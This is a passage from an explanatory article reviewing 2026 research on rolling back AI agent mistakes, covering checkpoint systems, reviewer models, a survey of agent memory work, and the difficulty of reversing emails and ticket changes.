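### AgentRewind's checkpoints

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent decide when to go back. The software saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision, containing the conversation so far and the files in the agent's working folder. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and write itself a note about what went wrong. The software then restores the files and conversation, adds the note, and lets the agent try again.

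The team built 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After every attempt, the agent learned only the first requirement it had failed. A run failed if the agent missed the same requirement five times in a row. With GPT-5.4 in the main agent program, checkpoints raised the success rate from 62.2% to 87.8%. They raised it by 23.2 and 15.8 percentage points in two other agent programs.

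In one task, an agent had to repair some software and catalogue a set of image files, six of which were damaged on purpose and had to stay that way. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. An agent without checkpoints created new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the mistake, which restored the exact files and kept its earlier repairs.

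Restoring only part of the state worked badly. When Zhuang and colleagues rewound the conversation but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding. Without the notes, it was 51.2%.

The team designed both the system and the tasks, and deliberately included steps in the tasks that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. AgentRewind also restores only files in the working folder, so it can't reverse a change in Jira. It relies on outside feedback to show that something is wrong, and Maya's agent had none because nobody complained until two hours after it had finished.

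*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this last problem with a separate reviewer model that checks the agent's progress at intervals, even if the agent doesn't request it. Success rates were up to 6.57 percentage points higher than with the methods it was compared against. But the reviewer will miss the mistake if it also treats "stale" as meaning "no update in 90 days".

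### How much of the problem rollback covers

Work of this kind is still unusual. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. They sorted them by what each one dealt with, and rollback was the rarest category:

| Capability | Works |
|---|---|
| Retrieving stored information | 269 |
| Updating it | 127 |
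| Auditing how the agent used it | 88 |
| Forgetting it | 66 |
| Rolling back | 27 |

Even the count of 27 works, about 6%, overstates the help available to a ticketing team, because it combines restoring an agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world. Maya's team would need the last of these, which Ding and colleagues say is rarer still. Their collection covers selected research rather than products, so commercial tools may offer more.

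Restoring only the agent often isn't enough either. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs that a model had labelled. According to the labels, returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. If Maya's agent were restored to 14:00 with the same request and the same idea of "stale", it would probably close the same tickets.

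A restored agent may also repeat actions that already took effect. Wang and colleagues cite frameworks in which an agent can send a payment again after a rollback, because it no longer has a record of the first one. Idempotency keys stored outside the agent can prevent this if the payment service recognises them.

### Emails and refused reversals

None of these systems can take back an email. Once the recipient's mail server has accepted a message, the copy is on a computer the sender doesn't control, and the customer may already have acted on it.

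An undo log doesn't guarantee that a reversal in another system will work, because the reversal is a new request, subject to the rules and permissions in force when it arrives. Suppose an agent closes WEB-518 and its software saves the instruction "move back to 'In progress'". By the time anyone uses that instruction, an administrator may have changed the workflow, or someone may have deleted the ticket. The team will probably also have revoked the agent's token, so the reversal will have to run under another account.

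A provider could promise to accept reversals for a fixed period, much as Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Without such a promise, the agent's software can only record how to attempt a reversal.

Planarian's refusal to run requests that it can't reverse is still a useful model. A tracker's connector could let an agent make reversible changes and hold the others until a person approves them or a fixed time passes. For example, it could close a ticket immediately but hold the email to the customer until the next day. Maya's team learned of the mistake after two hours, so it could have cancelled the emails about the 510 wrong closures before they went out. However, customers whose tickets the agent had closed correctly would have heard a day late.
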